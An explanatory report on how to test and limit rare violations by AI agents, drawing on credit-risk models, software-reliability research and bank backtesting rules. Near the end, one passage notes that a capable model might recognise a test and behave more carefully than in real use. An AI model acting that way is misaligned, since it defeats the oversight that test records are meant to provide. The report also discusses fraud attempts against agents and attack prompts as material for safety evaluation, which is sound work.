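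### Borrowing a model from credit risk

Banks face the same problem with loans, because a recession can make many borrowers default at once. Oldrich Vasicek developed a simple way to represent this in notes from 1987 and 1991, including *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991). In its usual form, each borrower has a score

Y = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z.

M is a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The borrower defaults if Y falls below a threshold set so that the average default probability is p. The correlation ρ determines how much the common factor matters. When ρ is 0, borrowers default independently, and when it is 1, either all of them default or none do.

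In a large portfolio, individual luck averages out and only the common factor is left. The default rate that the bank will exceed only with probability 1 − c is then

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(c)) / √(1 − ρ)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that its credit formula uses this model with c at 99.9%. The committee wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan and not on the rest of the portfolio, and essentially only models of this type have that property.

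For the office agent, an episode takes the place of a loan and a violation takes the place of a default. The common factor could be the quality of the year's updates or the number of fraudulent emails in circulation. With p at 1 in 100,000, the model gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Violations exceeded in only one year in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 5% | about 250 |
| 12% | about 660 |
| 24% | about 1,600 |
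| 50% | about 3,300 |

The average is 20 violations a year in every row, so the result depends almost entirely on the correlation, which nobody has measured for AI agents. Under the Basel rules, banks may estimate default probabilities themselves but must use a prescribed correlation. For companies, it ranges from 12% to 24%, with the highest values for the safest borrowers, according to *Vasicek single-factor portfolio model*, a documentation page for the software package merton. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for large or unregulated financial institutions. There is no reason to think these figures suit software. An office company would also struggle to estimate its own correlation, because a year of operation contains millions of episodes but only a few updates.

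Assuming a normal distribution can distort the estimate as much as using the wrong correlation. With ρ at 24%, the model puts the probability of a year as bad as agent B's at about 1 in 400,000, when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. A normal common factor represents conditions that get gradually better or worse, whereas a faulty update is more like a switch. Kupiec notes in *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* that the standard model also treats the average default probability as fixed and known, but an AI agent's average violation probability is neither fixed nor known. The model is useful for showing how quickly a small correlation makes a bad year worse, but the company should also work through specific scenarios such as a faulty update.

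### A limit for the whole fleet

The company therefore also needs a limit on the number of violations by the whole fleet, meaning all copies of the agent in use. It could require that the probability of more than 200 violations in a year be at most 1 in 10,000. Agent A easily meets this limit, but agent B fails it. A stricter per-episode limit would be a poor substitute. If bad updates became ten times rarer, B would average only 2 violations a year, but a year with a bad update would still have 20,000.

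The company can enforce a fleet limit by stopping the agent when the year's count of violations reaches a set number, and it doesn't need to know the correlation to do this. A stop at 40 violations would interrupt agent A about once in 19,000 years. Agent B commits about 55 violations a day after its bad update, so it would reach 40 on the first day. This works only if the company discovers violations quickly. If discovery took 72 days, as it did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, B would commit about 3,900 violations before anyone counted the first.

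The company could also give each update to 1% of customers for a week before releasing it to everyone. The bad update would cause about four violations on average in that time, with a 98% chance of at least one. A fault that appears only later, such as at the end of the tax year, would still reach all customers.

Fleet limits are harder to manage when many firms deploy the same model. Suppose 100 firms each run an agent like B for 2 million episodes a year. If their bad years are independent, one of the firms has a bad year about every ten years. If bad years come from an update that all the firms receive, they happen only once every 1,000 years on average, but all 100 firms are affected at once and commit 2 million violations in total. Each firm's own records and limits look the same in both cases, so no firm can manage the shared risk alone.

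The model's developer is best placed to hold the shared budget, because it decides when updates go out and can withdraw a bad one from everyone at once. It could also stagger updates so that no more than a tenth of firms receive a new version in the same week. But the developer can't see every wrong payment in its customers' accounts, so firms would have to report violations to it promptly. The developer also profits from a loose limit, which is a good reason for a regulator, or insurers covering many of the firms, to set the size of the budget. Each firm would remain responsible for faults in what it controls, such as its own tools and approval rules.

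Firms could trade their shares of a risk budget. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* describes a market-based method for dividing one budget among several agents. In tâtonnement, a coordinator adjusts the price of risk until demand matches supply, so the risk goes to those who gain most from it. Trading could work for independent violations, but it would do little about a shared fault such as a bad model update, because a firm that sells its share but keeps using the model is still exposed to the fault.

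## How much testing shows that a limit is met before release?

Showing that the office agent meets its ordinary limit takes about 300,000 trial episodes without a violation, and showing that it meets its severe limit takes about 600 million. Testing before release can show that the agent meets the ordinary limit, provided the trials resemble real use, but the severe limit needs other kinds of evidence.

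### The zero-failure rule

The hardest unacceptable agent to catch is one just above the limit, which completes n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − ε)^n. To keep the test error at or below α, the company needs

(1 − ε)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − ε) is almost exactly ε when ε is small, gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / ε.

For a test error of 5%, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the company divides 3 by the limit to get the number of test episodes it needs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Reducing the test error to 1% raises that number only from 300,000 to 460,000, but making the limit ten times stricter multiplies it by ten. At 2 million episodes a year, the ordinary test requires as many episodes as about eight weeks of normal business, and the severe test as many as 300 years.

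The rule catches agents that exceed the limit, but it also fails many that meet it. An agent with half the permitted violation probability has a 22% chance of passing. For a 95% chance of passing, an agent's violation probability must be about 1/58 of the limit.

The rule also requires 300,000 different tasks, or close to that many. Suppose an agent always fails on 1 task in 100,000 and never on the rest. If the company runs 3,000 tasks 100 times each, it has run 300,000 episodes but has only a 3% chance of including a task on which the agent fails.

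### What one violation does to the count

A single violation doesn't prove that the agent exceeds its limit, but the company then needs more episodes to show that it doesn't. A test that allows up to c violations must satisfy

e^(−nε) × [1 + nε + (nε)²/2! + … + (nε)^c/c!] ≤ α.

For a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a test error of 5%, this gives:

| Violations allowed | Episodes needed | Chance that an agent at half the limit passes |
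|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 57% |
| 10 | 1.70 million | 77% |

Longer tests are less likely to fail good agents, but the company has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. If it plans for zero violations, sees one, and then extends the trial to 474,000 episodes, an agent at the limit has two chances to pass, and the test error rises to 7.6%.

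The company will usually want to fix whatever caused the violation. But the repaired agent is a new agent, so the earlier clean episodes no longer count in full. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure.

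### Why testing can't show very low rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must not exceed 1 in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once every 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

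Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

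Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion requirement takes only about 1.3 years of testing. An office agent partly fits this description. If an episode takes a minute, 10,000 simulated copies could complete 600 million episodes in six weeks. Testing one version of one agent this way would be physically possible but expensive, at $60 million if each episode cost a hypothetical 10 cents.

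Even if simulation makes very large numbers of tests practical, confidence in the results depends on whether the test equipment is trustworthy, including the "oracle" that decides whether each result is correct, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). No staff could read 600 million transcripts, so another program would have to look for violations. If that program misses one violation in five, 300,000 episodes in which it finds none support a limit of only 1 in 80,000. Tests in a simulator that contains no fraudulent invoices also cannot show how the agent handles them.

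Belief formed before the test can help, but only if it has good grounds. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion and sees a period without failures should expect an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. After 300,000 clean episodes, that person would give the office agent a 50% chance of completing the next 300,000 without a violation and a 13% chance of completing a full year. A good record with earlier products adds only limited support. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the estimated chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes and far too low to support a claim of 5 in a billion.

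### Letting a cap carry part of the case

The best response to these results is to design systems so that no single piece of software needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance for nuclear plants that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants achieved lower overall risks by adding separate safety mechanisms.

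The office company could do the same with its approval rule for payments above $1 million. Suppose the agent attempts a wrong payment of that size in at most 1 in 100,000 episodes, and the approval system lets through at most 1 in 2,000 of those attempts. The combined probability is then at most

1/100,000 × 1/2,000 = 5 in a billion.

The company can keep the total test error at 5% by allowing 2.5% for each part. It would then need about 369,000 clean episodes for the agent and 7,400 wrong payments that the approval system stops, instead of 600 million episodes.

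The second figure must measure how the approval system performs on the wrong payments that the agent actually attempts. The block works regardless of what the invoice looks like, but an invoice that deceives the agent may also deceive the tired accountant who approves the payment. A second language model reading the same invoice would be an even worse approver.

For a simple block, the company can also argue that the block probably has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini call evidence for this the "probability of perfection" kind, and distinguish it from evidence that a program fails rarely. An engineer can inspect a ten-line payment rule and reasonably conclude that it is probably correct, but nobody can do that for a language model with billions of parameters. The company should still treat its calculation cautiously. Strigini (2025) notes in his slides *Undependable dependability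 claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming extremely improbable accidents are often wrong.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

A count of violations doesn't distinguish a task that nearly went wrong from one that was never risky. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to that query with a specified bad output. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually look harmless on one attempt, but that probability is a sign that a slightly different query might be much more likely to produce the bad output.

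They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of queries above a high score often follows

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

In the Gumbel-tail method, the researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest test scores and extend it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose that 1 task in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln q falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln q falls by another quarter each time the tasks become ten times rarer. The forecast is then 0.56% for the riskiest task in 10,000 and 5.4% for the riskiest in a million, though the company has tested only about 1,000 tasks.

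In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries per substance as the test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

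The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers had a typical error of only a factor of 1.5.

The violation probability is an average over all tasks, so it differs from the highest elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output across a whole deployment. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were typically off by a factor of 20. With an error of that size, a forecast of 20 violations a year could mean 1 or 400. The method is therefore useful for finding danger early, but it can't show that a limit is met.

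Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a more systematic weakness. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they applied the forecast to real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason is that the forecast extends a line fitted to the test prompts, so it cannot account for a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test but appears in a larger deployment. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

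Their solution is to train the model so that its worst scores do lie near the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in the two main experiments. The training needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. All the trained models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

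### Making rare failures more common in tests

Measuring a small elicitation probability can itself take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often, draw answers from it, and give each harmful answer the weight

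probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version.

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence gets a weight of one ten-thousandth of a failure. The average weight across all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. This method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

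The method needs access to the model's weights, so an office company that rents its model would need the developer to run it. The experiments covered single answers, not agents that act through tools. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of creating an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for comparing such methods that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety decisions.

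### Testing one milestone at a time

Some violations require several things to go wrong in order. To steal money through the office agent, a fraudster might need it to open a message, accept new bank details for a supplier, prepare a payment and send it. A company can test each milestone separately by starting the agent from a prepared state just before it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a "clean sheet" (no successes at any milestone) implies about an attacker or agent that keeps trying.

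Let k be the number of milestones, B the total number of attempts at individual milestones, and p the chance of passing a milestone on one attempt. If every failure erases all progress, success requires k passes in a row. There are about B places where such a run could start, and each works with probability p^k, so the risk is about

B × p^k.

If progress survives a failure, the k passes can occur anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose those attempts, so the risk is about

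(B × p)^k / k!.

Both formulas assume that success remains unlikely. With 100 attempts, four milestones and a 0.1% chance of passing each milestone, the risk is about 1 in 10 billion if failures erase progress and 1 in 240,000 if they don't.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts the models could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, with a test error of 2.5%. The 40 failures are compatible with a success chance of up to 8.8% per attempt at every milestone. If a failure erases earlier progress, these results support up to 169 attempts at the task, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If progress is kept after a failure, they support only 10.

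This gives the office company a reason to delete unconfirmed changes to its records at the end of each episode. If a supplier's new bank details stay in the records after a failed fraud, the next attempt starts one step closer to success. Deleting them would make the same test results support a much stronger claim.

The gain disappears for violations that take only one mistake, such as choosing the wrong recipient. It also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests don't check. This is the assumption that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever happened before. An attacker might learn from failures or find a route that skips a milestone. One hidden cause, such as a badly configured account, might also make every milestone easy at once.

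### Tuning a threshold with conformal risk control

A company can use its trials to set the threshold at which an agent stops and asks for help, instead of using them to test a finished agent. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing this threshold with a guarantee on the average failure rate. Like the scenario approach, it works for any distribution of cases. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adapts it to agents by treating a whole episode as one case.

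Each step receives a risk score from 0 to 1, for example because a search result doesn't support the answer or a tool has returned an error. The method combines the scores as

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

so one very risky step or several moderately risky ones give a high total. The agent proceeds only if S is at or below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the company takes n completed episodes, has someone check which ones failed, and finds the highest threshold for which

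(1 + failures that the threshold would let through) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 amounts to counting the next episode as a failure. If that episode is exchangeable with the others, meaning it was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence, the probability that it fails and gets through is at most ε.

With a limit of 8% and 999 past episodes, the threshold may let through up to 79 failures. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the company needs at least 99,999 checked episodes, and with that minimum the threshold must not let any failures through. That is about a third of the 300,000 episodes that the zero-failure rule requires, because the guarantee is weaker. This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of episodes the company might have collected, and doesn't give 95% confidence in the particular threshold the company chose.

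Opoku and Banahene tested the method with a limit of 8% on a program without a language model that looked up passages, sometimes used a counting tool, and answered questions. Halfway through, they made the tasks harder and the searches less reliable. A threshold based only on the final answer then let through failures in 35.5% of tasks, and a fixed threshold based on the whole episode let them through in 22.9%. The full method gives more weight to past episodes that resemble the current one and becomes more cautious when there are few of them. It let through failures in 5.5% of tasks, but stopped 86% of tasks to do so.

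The 5.5% also understates the failure rate among the answers users received, because the paper calculates it over all tasks, including those the method stopped. Only about 14% of tasks got through, so roughly 40% of those answers were failures. An office agent with that record would interrupt people 1.7 million times a year and still be unreliable when it didn't. The test was deliberately severe, but it shows how quickly the guarantee stops being useful when conditions change.

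### When test episodes differ from real ones

All these methods assume that the test episodes resemble real ones in the ways that matter. The zero-failure rule needs trials drawn from the tasks customers will give the agent, the Gumbel-tail forecast needs every important kind of query in its sample, and conformal risk control needs exchangeable episodes. Milestone tests need the transport assumption. If the test episodes differ from real ones in ways that matter, running more of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the difference.

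A small change in tasks can push an agent over its limit. Suppose 1% of real episodes involve foreign tax forms, which the trials did not include, and the agent commits a violation in 1% of those episodes. They alone add a violation probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times the office agent's limit. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past queries or a small beta test, which would help with existing kinds of work. But customers may give an agent new kinds of work because it did well on the old ones.

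The average task is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because they look for the worst one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one query, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A fraudster can easily try 25 versions of an email and send the best one to every customer. The company therefore needs separate tests by people trying to cause violations, and shouldn't average their results with those from ordinary tasks.

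A capable model might also recognise that it is in a test, perhaps because the customers have invented names or the bank's replies look artificial, and behave more carefully than it would in real use. A clean record would then show only how it behaves in tests. The company could remove some of these clues by replaying real tasks, with the customers' permission, on realistic copies of their email and payment systems. It could also compare the results with those from a small, closely supervised release, although so few episodes would reveal only a large difference.

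A company can allow for differences between its trials and real use by testing against a stricter limit. If its limit is 1 violation in 100,000 episodes and it believes real use may be up to ten times riskier than its trials, it can test for 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million episodes without a violation. The factor of ten is a judgement, however, and no fixed factor is large enough against an attacker who finds a message that causes a violation every time.

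## How do bank supervisors backtest a tail-risk measure?

Once a risk model is in use, a bank can backtest it by comparing its forecasts with what actually happens. The model forecasts a value at risk (VaR) each day, and the backtest counts the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded the forecast. A 99% VaR allows an exception on about 1 day in 100, a far looser limit than the office agent's 1 in 100,000, so a year of trading usually produces a few exceptions.

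### Counting exceptions over 250 days

The method dates from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which applied to banks that calculated their capital with internal models. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the last 12 months (about 250 trading days). An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average.

The capital rules of the time used a ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses a one-day VaR. VaR measures the risk of the positions a bank holds at the close of business, and a large bank changes its positions so much in ten days that comparing a ten-day VaR with the actual result would mean little. Daily forecasts also give 250 separate results a year, while ten-day forecasts give only 25.

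If exceptions are independent of one another, their number follows a binomial distribution:

P(k exceptions) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k).

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. By this formula, an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years and exactly five in 6.7%.

### Why there are three zones

A supervisor who judges models by this count can reject an accurate model or accept an inaccurate one. The second mistake is the banking counterpart of the test error α. The table shows how often each mistake happens at three possible cut-offs. "97% coverage" means that losses stay within the forecast on 97% of days, so the model has three times as many exceptions as it should.

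| Reject the model at | Accurate model rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No cut-off lets the supervisor reliably accept accurate models and reject inaccurate ones. If the supervisor rejected models with seven or more exceptions, it would rarely reject an accurate one, but an inaccurate model with 97% coverage would pass 37.5% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to five would reduce that to 12.8%, but the supervisor would then reject one accurate model in nine.

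Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calculates that a bank that reports its 97% VaR as its 99% VaR would hold about 20% too little capital if its results were normally distributed, and 27% too little under one common fat-tailed distribution.

The Basel Committee therefore defined three zones rather than a single cut-off. Up to four exceptions (green) raise no concern by themselves. Five to nine (yellow) could come from an accurate or an inaccurate model, and ten or more (red) almost certainly come from an inaccurate one. The yellow zone begins at five because that is the smallest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. The chance is 95.88% for five, compared with 89.22% for four. The red zone begins at ten, where the chance reaches 99.99%.

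An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone in a year and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red zone. The first figure is higher than 5% because the yellow zone starts at five exceptions, while the 95.88% is the probability of five or fewer. A model with 98% coverage, which produces twice as many exceptions as it should on average, stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time, so a green result is only limited evidence that a model is accurate.

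### What exceptions cost a bank

Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold market-risk capital of at least its average VaR over the past 60 days times a multiplier that rose with the number of exceptions. The current rules apply smaller multipliers to expected shortfall instead, but the highest multiplier is still a third larger than the lowest.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance of this many or fewer with an accurate model | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current rules |
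|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | 89.22% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 95.88% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 98.63% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 99.60% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 99.89% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 99.97% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 | Red | 99.99% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A bank with an average VaR of $100 million would have needed $300 million of capital in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten.

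The Committee chose the multiplier increases to bring an inaccurate model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If results are normally distributed, the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4. Fat tails would require a larger multiplier, and the Committee took them into account when it set the increases.

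Graded penalties also make the supervisor's mistakes less harmful. A bank that has an accurate model but gets five exceptions through bad luck needs 13% more capital, but it can keep using the model.

In the yellow zone, the bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. The burden of proof is on the bank, which has to explain each exception. The most serious causes are basic errors, such as misreporting an overseas office's positions or dividing by 250 where the formula calls for 225. An unexpected burst of volatility is a better excuse, because nearly every model would miss it.

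In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in "the most extraordinary circumstances". The Committee had in mind a sudden, lasting change in how markets behave. Ten exceptions might then have a single cause, and the binomial calculation, which treats each day as independent, would overstate the evidence against the model.

### Testing the rate of exceptions

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a more formal test of whether exceptions occur at the promised rate. For x exceptions in T days, with f = x/T as the observed rate, the test statistic for a 99% VaR is

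LR(rate) = 2 ln{[(1 − f)/0.99]^(T − x) × (f/0.01)^x}.

This likelihood ratio compares how probable the results are at the observed rate f with how probable they are at 1%. The statistic is zero when f is exactly 1%, and in large samples it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time for an accurate model. Over 250 days, four exceptions give 0.77, six give 3.6 and seven give 5.5, so a supervisor using the 3.84 threshold would reject the model at seven.

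Unlike the Basel zones, the test can also reject a model for overestimating risk. One exception in 500 days, when five are expected, gives a test statistic of 4.8.

A year of data is too little for the test to work well. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that, with one year of data, the test has only a 65% chance of detecting a bank whose "99%" VaR really covers 97% of days. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90%, but the supervisor has to wait longer for the result.

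Counting exceptions at several VaR levels makes flawed risk models slightly easier to detect. Campbell simulated a year of trading with changing volatility and tested three flawed models. A test that sorted results into four ranges caught the crudest model 33% of the time, compared with 26% for Kupiec's test. For historical simulation, a method many banks use, the rates were 15% and 12%.

### Testing for clusters

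A model can have the right number of exceptions in a year and still fail badly if they all come in the same week. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised researchers for testing only the overall rate. His method also tests whether an exception on one day makes another more likely the next day.

Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, all on consecutive days in the middle of the year. The year contains 249 pairs of neighbouring days:

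| | Exception the next day | No exception the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After an exception | 3 | 1 |
| After a day without one | 1 | 244 |

An exception followed another 75% of the time, but followed an ordinary day only 0.4% of the time. Christoffersen's test compares the probability of this sequence when the chance of an exception may depend on the previous day (L₁) with its probability when the chance is the same every day (L₀):

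L₁ = 0.75³ × 0.25 × (1/245) × (244/245)^244

L₀ = (4/249)^4 × (245/249)^245

LR(clustering) = 2 ln(L₁/L₀) = 23.5.

The threshold is again 3.84, so the model fails by a wide margin. If the four exceptions had been weeks apart, the statistic would have been 0.13. A joint test adds the statistics for rate and clustering and has a threshold of 5.99. Here the total is 24.3, almost all of it from clustering.

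Yet this bank is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at the minimum. Campbell argues that four such losses in a row may be a stronger sign of poor risk management than eight spread evenly over time, even though only the eight would raise the multiplier. A cluster suggests that the forecast is responding too slowly to a riskier market. The bank is then short of capital for days at a time, and a string of unexpected losses can be harder to survive than the same losses spread out.

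Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days, so it won't detect exceptions that tend to come exactly a week apart. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the time between exceptions instead. Campbell reports that in one setting it detected an inaccurate model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the original test. The joint test is slightly worse than the clustering test alone at finding clusters when the overall exception rate is right. In another of Campbell's examples, it detected a model with clustered exceptions 50% of the time, compared with 56% for the clustering test.

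### What the current rules add

The current Basel rules keep the 250 days and the three zones, though they call the yellow zone amber. They have no formal test for clustering. Most of the additions concern which results count and how closely the model matches each part of the bank.

The first addition is a stricter definition of profit and loss. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* requires banks to compare VaR with both *hypothetical* and *actual* profit and loss. To calculate the hypothetical figure, which VaR is meant to forecast, the bank revalues yesterday's closing positions at today's prices. The actual figure also includes trading during the day, and can reveal risks that the model was not designed to measure. The bank counts exceptions separately for each and uses the larger number. In 1996 the Committee only urged banks to develop both tests.

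The current rules exclude fees and commissions from both figures. Suppose a bank forecasts a VaR of $10 million, loses $11 million on its positions and earns $2 million in fees. If it includes the fees, its loss is $9 million and no longer counts as an exception. Most banks used to test their models on results that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day, according to *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* by Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson.

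The Basel Committee now counts a day as an exception if the bank's VaR or its profit and loss for that day can't be calculated. Gaps in a bank's records therefore can't improve its score, whether they are accidental or deliberate.

A bank may ask to disregard an exception caused by a risk factor with too little price data to model, but only if the separate capital it already holds against that factor exceeds the whole loss. If a trading desk with a VaR of €1 million loses €1.5 million, that capital must exceed €1.5 million, not just the €500,000 above the VaR.

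Each trading desk must also pass its own backtest. A desk loses the right to use the internal model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are lenient, since an accurate model would average 2.5 and about 6. In the Committee's binomial table, a desk with 97% coverage has a 96% chance of staying within the limit of 12. A desk with 95% coverage has about a 52% chance. But with a stricter cut-off of five exceptions, about five desks would fail every year at a bank with 50 accurate desks.

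### Does the model include the real risks?

A model can pass a backtest without measuring the right things. It might omit one source of risk, exaggerate another, and still have about the right number of exceptions. The profit-and-loss attribution test looks for this problem by checking whether the model accounts for the desk's ordinary gains and losses.

Each day, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss using only the risk factors and pricing formulas in its risk model. It then compares this with the hypothetical profit or loss from the more detailed systems that produce its daily accounts. After 250 days, it calculates two measures of agreement:

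| Zone | Rank correlation | Largest gap between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 |

A desk is green only if it meets both conditions, and a bad enough result on either measure makes it red. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the model ranks days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the share of days below each profit or loss in the model with the share in the desk's actual results. If the model shows losses above $1 million on 10 days out of 250 and the desk had 45, the gap is 35/250, or 0.14, and the desk is red.

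Each measure detects errors that the other misses. A model that always shows half the true profit or loss has a rank correlation of 1, but the gap is about 0.16 if results are normally distributed. A model that shows the right gains and losses but on the wrong days has no gap, but its correlation is poor.

A red desk must use the standardised approach, a formula set by the Committee, until it returns to green and has met its backtesting limits over the past 12 months. An amber desk can keep its model but needs extra capital. A bank can use internal models only if at least 10% of its market risk capital comes from desks that qualify.

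Every trading day provides evidence for the attribution test, so the supervisor needn't wait for rare losses. But the test checks whether the model values positions correctly after prices have moved, so it can't show whether the model assigns realistic probabilities to large price movements.

### Too few exceptions in calm years

Early studies found that banks' VaR forecasts were usually too high. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Exceptions occurred on fewer than 0.5% of days on average. At four of the banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss it was meant to forecast.

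*Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found that Canada's six largest commercial banks were even more cautious. They had 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, whereas accurate forecasts would have produced 74. The paper estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%, partly because they underestimated how often losses in one business would coincide with gains in another.

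Banks have reason to report a cautious VaR, because supervisors penalize them for too many exceptions but not for too few. Many banks also included fee income in their results, which made exceptions rarer. But overstating VaR makes the backtest less informative, because a bank that reports twice its true VaR can take on considerably more risk before any exceptions appear.

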